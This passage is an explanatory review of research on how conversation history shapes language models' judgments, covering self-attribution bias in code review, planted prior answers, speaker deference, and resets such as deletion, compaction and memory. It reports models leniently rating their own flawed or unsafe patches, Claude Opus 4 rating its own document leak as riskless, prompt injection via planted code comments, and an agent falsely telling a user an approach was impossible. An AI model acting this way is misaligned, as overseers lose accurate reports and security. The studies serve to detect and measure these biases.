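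Armstrong asked every pair in both orders but didn't report this comparison. The other results are mixed. The similarity between two questions' directions, which doesn't depend on their order, correlated with coupling at 0.43 to 0.85, which is compatible with logical consistency. But if the sign depends mainly on which question comes second, many pairs should show different coupling when their order is switched. Logical consistency is also a poor fit for the reversal under a new system prompt, since the relation between being a sport and being a hobby doesn't depend on who is answering.

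Some coupling between answers would be worth keeping, and Armstrong acknowledges that removing it may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency across turns. But coupling does harm when the first answer is wrong. Suppose the model has wrongly approved the discount patch and the programmer then asks whether the rounding is correct. Answering "yes" would be consistent with the approval, but a useful reviewer would check the rounding in the code and withdraw the approval if the rounding was wrong.

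### Does behavior persist, or do similar questions follow one another?

Carryover can also affect whole types of behavior, such as refusing requests. *Old Habits Die Hard* treats a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which the behavior is present or absent at each turn. It measures carryover by adding the probability that a present behavior stays present to the probability that an absent one stays absent. This sum is the trace of the chain's transition matrix. If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities would equal the overall rates of presence and absence, so the trace would be 1.

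Across Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average trace was 1.31. It was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions, and lowest for factual errors, at 1.12 and 1.13. On tests that left out refusal, the trace was between 1.02 and 1.23 for GPT-5 and between 0.99 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures probably overstate carryover, because the researchers put similar questions next to each other to keep each conversation coherent. A model that refuses to explain how to build one weapon will probably refuse the next such request in a new conversation too. In shuffled conversations, the trace was only slightly higher for refusal than for factual errors. *Old Habits Die Hard* concludes that carryover needs a consistent topic, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would explain the same result.

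A further check with Llama 3.1 8B held the question fixed and varied the preceding behavior. The probabilities from that check sum to traces of 1.03 to 1.20 (1.05 and 1.17 for refusal). These are all above 1, so some carryover remains, at least in this model, but much of the persistence in the main results may have come from the choice of questions.

Personality questionnaires also consist of similar questions in a row, and some early studies of models' "personalities" presented the items in batches. A model that calls itself both an introvert and an extrovert, as in Lin's example, may stop contradicting itself if both items appear in one context. Its personality will then look more coherent than it would if each item had a separate context. In reliability theory, this means the errors on different items become correlated. Positive correlations between errors inflate coefficients of internal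 consistency, much as memory inflates a test-retest correlation. Negative coupling, which Armstrong often found, could instead make batched answers look less coherent.

A study that asks related questions in one session can check for such effects by also asking each question separately. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, stories about two patients who needed the same kidney. One patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet might have contributed to the illness. The models held this patient responsible for the behavior about as much as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5 for models and 4.42 for people). But when asked who should receive the kidney, the models mostly chose at random, whereas most people chose the other patient.

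In the main runs, each model answered the questions in one conversation, as a human participant would, so its verdict on responsibility was in the context when it allocated the kidney. The researchers then ran every model again with each question in isolation and found the results "qualitatively unchanged", so the gap between judging responsibility and acting on it doesn't depend on having the earlier answers in the context. Individual ratings could still have changed without altering that pattern. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, batching left average accuracy almost the same but changed more than a tenth of the decisions.

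## Does a model judge a claim or action differently when it appears to be its own?

So far the programmer has written the discount patch herself. Suppose instead that she asks the model to write it and then asks, in the same conversation, whether it is safe to merge. The patch is now the model's own work, though the model has given no earlier verdict to stick to and she hasn't said what answer she hopes for. Coding agents often review their own changes this way.

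*Self-attribution bias* means rating an action or text more favorably when the conversation presents it as the rater's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping a patch or action the same and changing where it appeared in the context.

### The same patch in three places

In the baseline condition, the model sees the patch in a new context, in a user message that calls it a proposed patch. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears as an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model writes the patch and rates it in one reply.

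In the last two conditions, the structure of the conversation implies who wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues call this *implicit* attribution. Attribution is *explicit* when the prompt states who wrote it, as in "you wrote this".

The paper gives the number of models as ten, but its methods section lists eleven: three Claude models, four from OpenAI's GPT series, two open-weight GPT-OSS models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the results don't cover models from 2026.

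For the main coding task, the models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests that show whether a patch works. They then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely their patches were to be correct. A second coding task used *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. The researchers added code comments, supposedly from the maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. The models rated the security risk of the resulting patches or decided whether to approve them.

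In two further tasks, models acted through tools and read a text description of the screen. One used 200 scripted situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant facing replacement handled a company's email and could leak confidential documents.

### How much worse do the ratings become?

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well ratings separate working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, counting a tie as half.

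Suppose two passing patches have ratings of 8 and 6, and three failing patches have ratings of 5, 3 and 1. If we pair each passing patch with each failing one, the passing patch has the higher rating in all six pairs, so AUROC is 1. If the reviewer becomes more lenient and adds two points to every rating, AUROC is still 1 because the order hasn't changed. But if only the failing patches gain two points, they now have 7, 5 and 3. The passing patch rated 6 now ranks below the failing patch rated 7, and AUROC drops to 5/6, or about 0.83.

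When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore rose from 1 percent in a new context to 8 percent in the previous-turn condition and 11 percent in the same-turn condition. As in the example, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

AUROC can also miss part of the damage. If the programmer merges every patch rated 6 or higher, adding two points to all five ratings in the example lets through one broken patch, even though AUROC stays at 1.

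An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a reviewer that reads a patch without running it, so most of the failing patches probably had visible faults. A patch with a subtler fault might get a high rating in every context, and moving it between contexts would then make less difference.

In the security task, Khullar and colleagues kept only patches in which the model had followed the planted comment, so every approval was an error. In one setting, implicit attribution made the reviewer five times as likely to approve a patch.

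Some ratings of computer use reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals from low risk to high were five to ten times rarer. Random sampling would produce about as many in each direction, so it can't explain the pattern. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) had earlier found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

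The size of the computer-use effect is less certain because Khullar and colleagues excluded trials in which the model denied taking the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model may have best recognized the danger in those trials, so excluding them could make it appear more lenient than it is.

Khullar and colleagues varied Claude Sonnet 4's budget for hidden reasoning in the security task, and the bias did not shrink consistently as the budget grew. They suggest that it weakened in some cases because they removed the reasoning before asking for a rating, and a patch looks less like the model's own work without the long argument that led to it.

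### A preference for its own style

A model might also favor its own patch in a new context, with nothing to show who wrote it, because it rates code written in that style more highly. Researchers call this *self-preference*. One proposed cause is that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own text is predictable to it. Self-preference can also be justified, since a strong model's patches may be better.

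The two biases call for different comparisons. Self-preference shows up when a reviewer compares different texts, while self-attribution bias shows up when one text gets different ratings in different places. Here are some invented ratings for two equally faulty patches:

| Author of the patch | New context | Earlier assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 4 | 6 |
| Another model | 3 | 3.2 |

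In a new context, the reviewer rates its own patch one point higher than the other model's, which is self-preference. Moving the other model's patch into the assistant's turn adds 0.2 points, so position alone has little effect. Moving the reviewer's own patch there adds 2 points, 1.8 of which depend on the patch being both its own and in the assistant's turn.

Khullar and colleagues made this comparison by having the models rate one another's patches in both positions. The bias was by far the strongest when the reviewer had actually written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99.

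The comparison makes two simple explanations unlikely. If the new context helped only because its prompt sounded stricter, it would have improved reviews of other models' patches as much as reviews of the reviewer's own. If GPT-5 couldn't recognize the kinds of mistakes it makes, it would have missed them in the new context too, but there it separated good patches from bad almost perfectly.

Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognize their own answers in some way. This is plausible, because *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognize their own summaries. When extra training changed how well a model recognized its summaries, its preference for them changed correspondingly.

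Developers can miss this effect in testing because it depends on the model's own text. To test a reviewer, a developer would normally collect a fixed set of patches, place them in the conversation and check the ratings. If other models or people wrote those patches, the reviewer may do well on the test but worse in use, when it reviews what it has just written. The developer may also set the cutoff for approval too low. Developers have a reason to request the review in the same conversation, since this avoids processing the files again.

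The bias can also appear when the model didn't produce what it is rating. Ratings shifted in the 200 scripted computer situations, where no model had chosen the actions. Results for essays that the rating model hadn't written are hard to interpret because the paper's text describes shifts in the model's favor as more common, but its table of average shifts labels seven of ten models as more critical of essays presented as their own. The table may report the change in harmfulness ratings with the labels reversed, in which case those seven models were more lenient.

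### What else changes in a new context?

Moving the patch from the conversation to a new context changes its speaker from the assistant to the user. It also removes the history of how the patch was created and the rest of the conversation. Any of these changes could affect the rating.

The cross-model ratings are fairly good evidence that the speaker's role matters little for code, since another model's patch was rated only slightly higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn. Small differences in wording don't seem to matter much either. Khullar and colleagues tried baseline prompts that asked the model to judge fairly or objectively, or that said another model had written the patch, and the ratings barely changed.

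The effect of the history is harder to separate from the effect of the text. In the previous-turn condition, the researchers inserted a saved copy of the patch rather than having the model write it in that conversation. This matters little, since the visible text is the same either way. The saved copy did not include the hidden reasoning behind the patch, and the bias still appeared, so the bias doesn't depend on the model rereading that reasoning.

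The surrounding material could matter most in the security task. A model that wrote unsafe code had just read a comment recommending it. If that comment is still in the context when the model rates the patch, the model may assume the maintainers wanted the code, whoever wrote it. The paper's example prompts come from the correctness task and don't show whether the new context also contained the comment. The cross-model ratings rule out this explanation only if reviewers of other models' patches also saw the comments.

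For computer use, the new context also changes the question. In this baseline, the model rates the risk of an action that someone might take, while in the other conditions it rates one that has already happened. A model might rate a completed click as less risky because nothing bad has followed it in the conversation.

One reader of *Self-Attribution Bias* on LessWrong suggested that the effect may also come partly from the same content appearing twice in the context. Repetition alone would presumably raise the ratings of other models' patches too, so it explains the coding results poorly. It could still contribute where the actions came from a script.

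A stricter test would keep the request, the files and the patch the same, and change only whether the patch appears in a user message or an assistant message. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses a related design. The model either faces a user who disputes its answer, or receives the question, its own answer and the competing answer in one turn and picks the more accurate one. The second setup no longer presents the model's answer as an assistant message, but it also removes the user who disagrees, so either change could explain a difference in the results.

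### Telling the model who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that if the programmer opens a new context and adds "you wrote this patch", she will get about the same rating as without that sentence. They gave models identical insecure patches and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote them. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

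Labels have had larger effects elsewhere. When Panickssery and colleagues asked models to choose between two summaries and swapped the labels showing their sources, some models reversed their preference on some datasets. This is compatible with a small effect on ratings. If two summaries are almost equally good, a bias of a tenth of a point is enough to decide the choice but would barely change the average rating.

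Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect of explicit attribution. They recorded how eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then repeated each dilemma with an added sentence such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The claim was false, because they had chosen a position other than the model's favorite. Other versions attributed the same position to the user or to another AI assistant.

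Wang and Koch counted a trial as commitment if the model now gave the planted position a higher probability than its original favorite. (This stretches the word, since the model had never given the planted answer.)

| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |
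| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

Every model accepted the planted position more often when it was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as another AI's. The difference was 31 to 74 points in the three models with the largest differences, which Wang and Koch class as older, and 5 to 27 points in the other five. Age only roughly predicts the size of the difference, because DeepSeek-V3.2, which they class as older, came out well after Phi-4, which they class as newer. OpenAI's models fit the trend, with a difference of 74 points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5.4.

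In a test of the wording on 20 dilemmas, the effect came mainly from the word "your". GPT-4o accepted the planted position in 81 percent of trials with the full sentence, 24 percent without "Note that", 13 percent without "your", and 11 percent without either. Qwen-3.7-Max, by contrast, showed the effect with "your" alone, while none of the changes made much difference in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

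Newer models can still follow planted positions, even though their rates for "your" answer are low. When the added sentence was "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully", GPT-5.4 moved to the planted position in 85 percent of trials. It may have read the sentence as a request to choose that number. Since a neutral instruction had such a strong effect, the measure captures more than a model's tendency to stick to an earlier answer.

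The same problem affects a follow-up test in which Wang and Koch added an argument for the model's original favorite. In seven of the eight models, 26 to 47 percent of the trials that had switched still favored the planted position. Wang and Koch attribute this to the model having committed itself a round earlier. But the follow-up was a separate request that left out the model's first response and repeated the sentence about the planted answer. That sentence may have had the same effect again.

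### Do the two studies conflict?

The newer models' results don't conflict much. How often GPT-5.4 switches differs by only five points, which could easily occur alongside average ratings less than half a point apart. GPT-4o's results are harder to explain because it was in both studies, but the task is probably the reason.

"Your previous answer was 3" includes a number the model can repeat, while "You wrote this patch" contains no rating. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt also included a specific answer, and whose answer it was also affected the model's response.

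The tasks also differ in how much the model can base its judgment on besides its earlier choice. A reviewer can point to faults in a patch, but a moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so a model undecided between two positions has a fairly good reason to pick the one it chose before. In the patch example, a summary with the line "you approved this earlier" is riskier than one with "you wrote this", because it gives the model a verdict to repeat.

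Khullar and colleagues found the largest effects when the model's own text appeared in its own turn, which neither kind of sentence reproduces. A prompt that describes the model as the author is a weak substitute, and a researcher who tests only such prompts could wrongly conclude that the model reviews its own work fairly.

### When the claim belongs to someone else

Authorship can also matter when a model judges someone else's claim. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) gave five models one right and one wrong answer to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In one version, the prompt stated that the given answer was the correct one and asked, "Is this statement correct?" In the other, one speaker asked the question, a second answered it, and the model had to say whether the second speaker was correct.

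The table shows how often each model agreed with the answer, first as a statement and then as something a speaker had said.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 19.7% → 32.7% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 9.6% → 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 24.1% → 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 20.3% → 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 16.5% → 14.5% |

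The paper reports an average performance change of 9.24 percent, which is the average size of the ten changes in the table, in percentage points and regardless of direction. Overall accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in any model, because a model that agrees more often does better when the speaker is right and worse when the speaker is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B instead agreed less often with speakers.

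Part of the change may come from a difference in meaning. Calling something "the correct answer" is a strong claim, and a model could reasonably reject an incomplete answer that it would accept from a person in conversation. *DialDefer*, a larger study by the same group (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), includes an example in which a speaker is asked what archaeologists spend most of their time doing and replies "Digging". GPT-4o-mini accepted this from the speaker but rejected it as "the correct answer" because it was too simple. The benchmark counts the acceptance as an error, but the model may have applied a looser standard instead of deferring to the speaker.

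*DialDefer* measures the shift by adding the rise in agreement with right answers to the rise in agreement with wrong ones. For GPT-4o mini in the table above, the score is 14.9 + 13.0, or 27.9 points. A positive score means the model agrees more often when judging a speaker than when judging a statement. In the version published in July 2026, Rabbani and colleagues report an average magnitude of 15.9 points across five models and ten subject areas.

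The direction of the effect depends on the subject. In the January version, GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A single average would be close to zero and would hide both effects.

The speaker's label also affected the score, at least for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA. The score was 29.5 when the speaker giving the answer was labeled "User" and 11.8 when the label was "LLM", a difference of 17.7 points. The second score is still positive, so GPT-4o-mini still favored the speaker, but less, although the January version describes the change as a swing from deference to skepticism. Changing the speakers' names to suggest a different gender or ethnicity had much smaller effects.

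Both of these studies compare one way of presenting an answer with another, so they can't show how much the answer's presence alone influences a model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) adds two baselines that contain no answer. It also compares the bare sentence "The answer is X." with the same answer from an unnamed person, from named peers and from a panel of expert professors. As its title says, most of the conformity occurs even when the answer is attributed to no one. If the same is true of code review, the programmer gains little by hiding who approved the patch and has to remove the approval itself from the prompt.

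## Which kinds of reset remove the influence of the earlier conversation?

The programmer can try to undo the effect of the earlier conversation in the same chat by telling the model to ignore what she said, taking back her remark about shipping before lunch, or asking it to check the patch again carefully. Each of these adds a message but leaves the first approval in the context. She can also remove text by replacing the conversation with a summary, deleting the model's replies, cutting off the older turns, or pasting the patch into an empty chat, though these sometimes remove less than she would expect.

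### Asking the model to disregard what came before

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested eight operations on the same questions. The study used seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, all dating from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder set that covers many academic subjects, giving 14 pairs of model and benchmark.

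For each question, Shnaidman picked one wrong option in advance. In a scripted conversation, the user first said the answer "might be" this option, then was "pretty sure", and finally called it "definitely" correct, repeating the question each time. The user then backed down and suggested that the model might ignore the earlier preference. The last message contained the reset and the question again.

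The *residual effect*, which Shnaidman calls the hysteresis gap, is the part of the pressure's effect that remains after the reset:

residual effect = *p*(wrong answer after the reset) − *p*(wrong answer in a clean context).

For Mistral 7B on MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the chosen wrong answer was 0.091 in a clean context and 0.915 after the strongest pressure. When the user asked the model to "reset the conversation" and ignore the earlier preference completely, the probability fell only to 0.750, leaving a residual effect of 0.659. Of the questions Mistral answered correctly in a clean context, it got 80 percent wrong after the pressure and the reset. Shnaidman read the probabilities from the models' next-token scores, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

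The same instruction worked much better in some other cases. In Qwen2.5 7B, it left a residual effect of only 0.011 on TruthfulQA, but 0.262 on MMLU-Pro. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect on TruthfulQA was −0.058, so the instruction also failed to restore the clean judgment: the model rated the wrong answer less likely than if the user had never suggested it. The models in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* overshot in a similar way when a piece of evidence was withdrawn.

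Shnaidman counted a pair as restored only if it met five conditions. The residual effect had to be within 0.025 of zero. Accuracy could be at most one percentage point below its clean value, and the probability of the correct answer at most 0.025 below its clean value. The other two conditions limited how much more evenly the model spread its probability over the options.

| Operation | What the model receives besides the question | Pairs restored, of 14 |
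|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the earlier preference | The whole conversation | 2 |
| Retraction ("I was wrong earlier") | The whole conversation | 2 |
| Warning in the system message | The whole conversation | 2 |
| Request to verify the answer | The whole conversation | 3 |
| Neutral summary | A note that the user and model discussed some options | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the facts | A note that excludes the user's claims | 12 |
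| Truncation | An instruction to ignore any earlier preference | 14 |
| Deletion | Nothing | 14 |

The count of 2 for the plain instruction may be one too high. Only two pairs had a residual effect within 0.025 of zero, and in one of them, Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy dropped by 3.4 points. Either way, instructions rarely restored clean behavior in these models.

The request to verify was a weak form of self-checking because the model could not work through the question in writing. Shnaidman asked it to verify the options "internally" and return only a letter, then scored the next token. A reasoning model that writes out its check might do better, but the user's claims would still be in its context.

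Changing the topic within a chat is not a dependable reset either. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. Because the conversations were unrelated, the correct list at a change of topic was empty. On question-and-answer conversations, GPT-4o listed an earlier turn at 0.2 percent of the changes and Llama 3.1 8B at 88 percent, including some changes that Llama had recognized. OpenAI's o3 made almost no such errors on that set, but on casual personal chats it listed earlier turns at 31 percent of the changes, and still at 18 percent when a phrase announced the new topic. All ten models are now old, and a turn that a model lists as relevant may not affect its answer.

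### Replacing or cutting the conversation

Deletion was guaranteed a perfect score because Shnaidman's deletion prompt is identical to the clean baseline prompt. Each model should therefore have given the same probabilities in both conditions, apart from rounding. The score confirms that the procedure works, but it isn't evidence about the models. Truncation is a slightly better test because it kept the instruction to reset the conversation. That instruction made almost no difference when there was no conversation to reset.

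The summary failed in three pairs and the reconstruction in two. These failures must have come from the models' sensitivity to the new wording, because neither text indicated which wrong answer the user had preferred. The summary was the same for every question. The reconstruction repeated the question and options, stated that the dialogue had supplied no verified evidence, and excluded the user's claims. With 500 questions, a net loss of six correct answers was enough for a pair to fail.

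The experiment therefore mainly compares contexts that contain the user's preferred answer with contexts that don't. It can't show how well a real summary works, since a model summarizing a real conversation may well include that answer.

Shnaidman took five pairs with large residual effects, kept the final instruction to ignore the user, and removed the user's pushes one at a time. Removing only some of the pressure partly reduced the effects.

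| Pressure left in the context | Average residual effect |
|---|---|
| All three pushes | 0.462 |
| The weak and medium pushes | 0.408 |
| The weak push | 0.278 |
| None | 0.001 |

A single tentative suggestion had 60 percent of the full effect even after the user withdrew it. So if the programmer's chat software drops the oldest turns to save space, the approval rate may stay well above its clean value as long as any remark in favor of the patch remains.

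Shnaidman also kept the whole conversation and added "trusted evidence" to the instruction to ignore the user. Average accuracy rose from 0.368 with the instruction alone to 0.929, and the share of questions on which the model followed the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2 to 4.3 percent. Good evidence can apparently outweigh pressure from the user even when none of the conversation is deleted. But the evidence replaced the judgment the models made in a clean context rather than restoring it. On MMLU-Pro, the seven models averaged about 0.37 in a clean context and 0.90 with the evidence, which Shnaidman had built from the benchmark's reference answers. The programmer's nearest equivalent is a failing test, which should count against the patch however long the chat has gone on.

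The scripted conversations contained both the user's pressure and the model's replies to it. Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answers.

### Removing only the model's replies

A researcher can remove the model's replies and keep everything the user wrote. This removes the model's first approval but keeps the fact the programmer gave about oversized discounts and her hope of shipping before lunch.

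In *Do LLMs Benefit from Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 300 real conversations, most of them technical, and replaced each earlier model reply with a placeholder. They had four models answer every later message with and without the original replies, and used GPT-5 to judge which answer was better. In the first version of the study, removing the replies made little difference to answer quality for GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, but lowered it for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2.

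The effect depended on what the user was asking. About 36 percent of the messages were self-contained requests, and for these, answers written with and without the model's earlier replies did about equally well. On messages that followed up on something earlier, answers written without the replies won about 40 percent of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30 percent for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups give enough detail for the model to answer from the user's messages alone, but a complaint such as "the second one is wrong" does not.

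Old replies sometimes caused errors. One user asked for code using a technique called UMAP and later asked for a different technique, t-SNE. With the old code in the context, the model carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Without the old code, the model wrote correct code.

In a revised version of the study, the history contained replies from the original chats, many of them written by GPT-4 models. Removing these replies kept quality competitive for only one of the four models, while replacing them with one-sentence summaries did so for three. Removing replies helped the small DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B when they had written the replies themselves, but hurt them when the replies came from the original chats. This may be because a model follows its own text too closely, or because the original replies were better than the ones these two models wrote.

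The result also depended on what the judge saw. When GPT-5 judged the answers after seeing only the user's messages, those written without the earlier replies did at least as well as those written with them for all four models. A judge that has read the replies may favor answers that fit them, which would be the same kind of bias the study was meant to examine. But if the judge hasn't read them, it can miss that an answer ignores something it should have used.

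Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, avoided this problem by scoring most answers against known solutions. They used 627 tasks in which a user reveals the requirements over several messages. After each conversation, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had the model answer the last message again. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, both from 2026.

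The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small gain combines large improvements on some tasks with large declines on others. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the last answer in a programming task often builds on earlier code. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse on average, and the other four models improved.

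Some answers would have changed in any rerun, so Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, both with the original replies and with a placeholder in their place. Replacing the replies raised the score by 0.358 compared with keeping them. This is good evidence that the replies themselves mattered, but the 40 conversations were a selected set, so the size of the gain won't hold in general. A shorter context doesn't explain the gain, since a placeholder repeated to the length of the original reply had nearly the same effect.

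Replacing the replies was still far from a full reset. The models scored about 0.19 higher on average when the user stated all the requirements in one message than in the gradual conversations, and replacing the replies closed only about a seventh of that gap. The rest must come from something else, such as the user spreading the requirements over several messages.

In a further test on 237 conversations that had gone badly, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. The effect of a replacement had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the number of user messages between that reply and the end, so old replies mattered about as much as recent ones. If the same holds for code review, ten turns about tests and variable names do little to weaken the influence of the programmer's first approval.

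### What survives a new chat

Opening a new chat removes the transcript, but the software around the model may still supply material derived from it.

Coding agents often replace the conversation with a summary without the user asking. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor mostly handle long tasks by *compaction*. When the context is nearly full, the software has a model summarize the work, discards the old context and continues from the summary. In tests with two models that accept a million tokens, performance was nearly the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. This suggests that the summaries carry over much of the earlier conversation's influence, which a reset is meant to remove.

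A summary is likely to keep an earlier verdict. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Codex CLI uses, under which a summary should include "key decisions made". A second text introduces the finished summary as the work of another language model. The programmer's first approval could therefore reach the model as a settled decision, without the discussion that led to it. Attributing the summary to another model may weaken commitment to the verdict, as a change of author did for Gemma in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, but the model would still see the verdict and could repeat it.

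Summaries can also lose decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which a coding agent running Qwen3.8-27B found a way to do exactly what the user had asked. Before the agent built anything, the software compacted the conversation. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that point. With no compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also ran each method of compaction 35 times. The agent kept to its plan about twice as often when the method preserved all the user's messages and the agent's visible text as when it used an ordinary summary. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the summarizer didn't see. This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the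 method that did best, so the result shows that an agent can depart from its plan after compaction, but not how often this happens.

A summary may even contain an approval that nobody gave. Woolford and Suzuki cite research in which agents took unauthorized actions because their own summaries contained false approvals. They also report that Claude Code, after compaction, gives the model the location of the full transcript, so the agent can bring the old conversation back into its context by opening a file.

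Memory features carry information between chats that otherwise share no history. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two personal-assistant programs that write notes for later use. In one task, a user insisted that throwing away belongings is never right and asked for a method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant saved this as a preference. When asked in a new chat to write a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalog every item by that method.

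Across all tasks, answers in the new chat relied on the user's earlier claim in 68.1 percent of runs when the assistant had saved it and in 35.6 percent when it hadn't. The assistants chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were most inclined to accept anyway. But two results with one model, MiniMax-M3, suggest that the notes have an effect of their own. Correcting the stored note reduced failures by about six points, and a strong instruction not to save claims reduced them to the level of runs with no saved note. In 38.8 percent of all runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had.

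Newer models did better. In new chats, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 71 percent of runs in one program and 53 percent in the other, compared with 15 and 13 percent for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol also saved the claim less often. But a saved note still more than doubled the failure rate among the newer models.

Stored information about a user can make a model more agreeable in general. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models used more deferential and agreeing language with access to memories than without them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but reports no such increase in Llama 4 Scout. A model that remembers a programmer's preferences may therefore favor the programmer's patch in a new chat, even if no stored note mentions the patch.

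Asking the model whether it remembers anything is a poor check. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, the system prompt contained a summary of past conversations and an instruction not to reveal the summary's existence directly. Testing through a developer interface, as Lin advises, avoids this problem as long as the researcher doesn't add a memory tool.

Shared files and standing instructions need the same check. A coding agent in a new chat can still read the project, including a comment that calls the discount code "approved" or a task list that marks the review as finished. A system prompt stating that the team prefers quick merges will push the model toward approval in every new chat. If the researcher wants to study this influence as part of the setting, it should be present in both conditions.

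The new question can also reveal the old answer. Shnaidman tested several ways of mentioning a wrong answer once before asking the question, and followed each with an instruction to ignore any earlier preference. Saying that "some people mention" the answer raised its probability by an average of 16.5 percentage points over the clean context. Saying that the answer was incorrect still raised it by 7.2 points, and quoting it as a previous user's claim, with a note that the claim shouldn't count as evidence, raised it by 4.6.

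In a clean context, "Is this patch safe to merge?" is a better question than "Can you confirm that this patch is safe?", because "confirm" hints at the earlier verdict. "An earlier review approved this patch, but please ignore that" still reveals the verdict. In an information-matched reset, the programmer can state the shop's rule about discounts but should leave out that the rule once settled the matter.

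## When the clean answer and the conversational answer differ, which is the model's judgment?

Suppose the programmer runs her question many times, and the model approves the patch in 80 percent of clean contexts and in 95 percent of runs at the end of her conversation. A colleague asks what the model thinks of the patch. She could give either number, and researchers disagree about which one to trust.

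Some researchers treat the clean answer as the judgment and the influence of the conversation as contamination. In *ERGO*, Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that restarts a conversation when the model seems to be losing track of it, and they call the discarded material "accumulated noise". Shnaidman made a similar assumption when testing resets, counting a model as restored only if its probabilities came close to its clean ones.

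Others think that a conversation can improve an answer. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) argue that asking a model the same question in many separate chats can exaggerate its biases, because a model can correct for them when it sees its earlier answers.

Reliability theory suggests another view, in which a respondent has a separate true score for every set of conditions and none is truer than the others. The programmer would then report both rates and the context for each.

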